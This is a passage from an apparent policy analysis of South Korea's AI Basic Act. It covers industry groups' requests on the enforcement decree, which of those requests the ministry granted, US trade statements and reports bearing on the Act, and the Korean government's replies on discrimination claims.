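| Limit the data that the ministry may demand | ITIF | Apparently not granted |
| Delay enforcement or fines | CCIA, ITIF | Granted as ministry policy |
| Suspend Articles 31 to 36 themselves | BSA | Refused |

The ministry had no power to grant some of these requests. Article 32 bases the safety duty on training computation and requires companies to submit their results. A decree can set the threshold and add conditions, but it cannot replace computation as the measure or cancel the duty to submit. ITIF recognised this and addressed its request on computation to the National Assembly. Requiring court approval for every inspection would probably also mean amending Article 40.

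The BSA read the draft decree as counting worldwide revenue and asked for a change that would exempt companies with little or no business in Korea. The ministry could have agreed, because the decree sets the revenue thresholds, but the final version does not appear to include this change. This refusal supports the American complaint more than the others do, since the rule affects only companies without a Korean office and the ministry had a simple alternative.

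The CCIA complained that the three criteria were in low-ranking guidelines, and it successfully asked the ministry to move them into the decree. This may matter more than it looks, because a developer above the computation threshold can now rely on a binding text to argue that its system is not state-of-the-art or does not pose the required level of risk.

The CCIA also wanted to protect companies that launch a product while the ministry is still deciding whether it is high-impact AI. Under the CCIA's proposal, a company that had reasonably judged its product not to be high-impact would not be liable for missing safeguards during that time. The Act already gives much of this protection in practice, because the ministry can fine a company over those safeguards only after the company defies an order.

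On 22 December 2025, the BSA argued that pausing fines alone would not be enough. It said companies would still have to hand over documents, admit inspectors and obey orders, which could expose sensitive information and damage their reputations. The wider pause announced in January left the duties in force but addressed most of the BSA's practical concern. Korean start-ups had asked for the same relief, so the change was not simply a concession to foreign companies.

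### What the US government has said

Yoo (2025), in *Trump trade policy now big issue for South Korea's AI policy making*, reported that American trade policy was already a concern for the people drafting the decree in April 2025. The main official commitment came that November, after a summit between the two presidents. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025), both countries commit to ensuring that American companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on digital services.

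The commitment gives network usage fees and online platform regulations as examples but does not name the AI Basic Act. Neither does *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade*, the summary of the deal from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

The United States could still argue that the commitment covers the Act. The two examples follow the word "including," so they are not a complete list, and a chatbot is a digital service in the ordinary sense. The phrase "unnecessary barriers" would help American companies more than the promise of non-discrimination would, because even a rule that treats everyone alike can be an unnecessary barrier. An American company with forty Korean subscribers could use that phrase to object to the representative duty, but a Brazilian or Chinese company could not, since the commitment protects only American companies.

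USTR also released its latest annual report on foreign trade barriers on 31 March (USTR, 2026). Published accounts suggest that it does not name the Act as a barrier. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) describes a new section on AI procurement, in which USTR complains that the science ministry limited a tender for advanced AI chips to Korean companies in May 2025. That was eight months before the Act took effect. The newspaper's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier* (2026) lists the bill on digital platforms, limits on exporting location data, and network usage fees among the other complaints.

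*Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026), a critique of the report for the consumer group Public Citizen, gives further evidence. It reviews the report's attacks on technology regulation and says the report lists the EU's AI Act as a trade barrier. The only criticism of Korea's AI policy it describes is about procurement. St. Louis would probably have included an attack on Korea's AI law if the report had made one.

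The US Commerce Department's advice to exporters is also mild. Its International Trade Administration does not call the Act discriminatory. It describes the Act as "flexible but increasingly concrete" and tells companies to plan for it before they enter the market.

Other American officials have complained about how Korea enforces its laws. On 1 July 2026, the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes South Korea's Discriminatory Attacks on American-owned Businesses* (2026) announced a staff report accusing Korea of coercive investigations and massive fines. It highlights the treatment of Coupang, an American-owned online retailer. The case suggests how American politicians might react once investigations begin under the AI Basic Act, but it is not evidence about the Act itself, under which the ministry has generally not been investigating anyone.

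An American company that thinks the ministry has singled it out would get little direct help from the KORUS trade agreement. ITIF's *Korea's Regulatory Discrimination Against US Tech Firms Demands a Solution* (2026) explains that only governments can bring disputes under the agreement and rarely do so over one company's grievance. A company facing a fine of 20 million won could more realistically challenge it in a Korean court.

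### The Korean government's reply

Korea has mostly responded to the complaints Washington actually makes, which concern platforms and network fees. The trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, travelled to the United States in January 2026 to ease concerns about digital legislation, according to The Financial News' *Minister for Trade Yeo Han-koo Departs for U.S. to Address Misunderstandings* (2026). In April, The Korea Times (2026) quoted an official at the presidential office who called the claims of discrimination "contrary to the facts" and said Korea stood by its November pledge.

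*What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea's Digital Barriers* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) quotes a science ministry official who cited "specific circumstances" when discussing the chip tender.

The ministry defends the Act itself in more general terms. Kim Kyung-man of the ministry told reporters in January that Korea was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus", Jie reports. The ministry also pointed to the low fines and the grace period, which officials said they might extend as international standards and the market develop. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about cost, but it does not address the Korean companies' fear that the ministry will pursue only the violators it can easily reach.

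The ministry's first cases after the pause could seem to support either complaint. If it begins with companies whose offices it can visit, most will probably be Korean. If it begins with companies that failed to appoint a representative, every company it fines will be foreign, because a company with a Korean office cannot commit that violation. Neither result would show bias unless the ministry also treated Korean and foreign companies differently when enforcing a duty they share.
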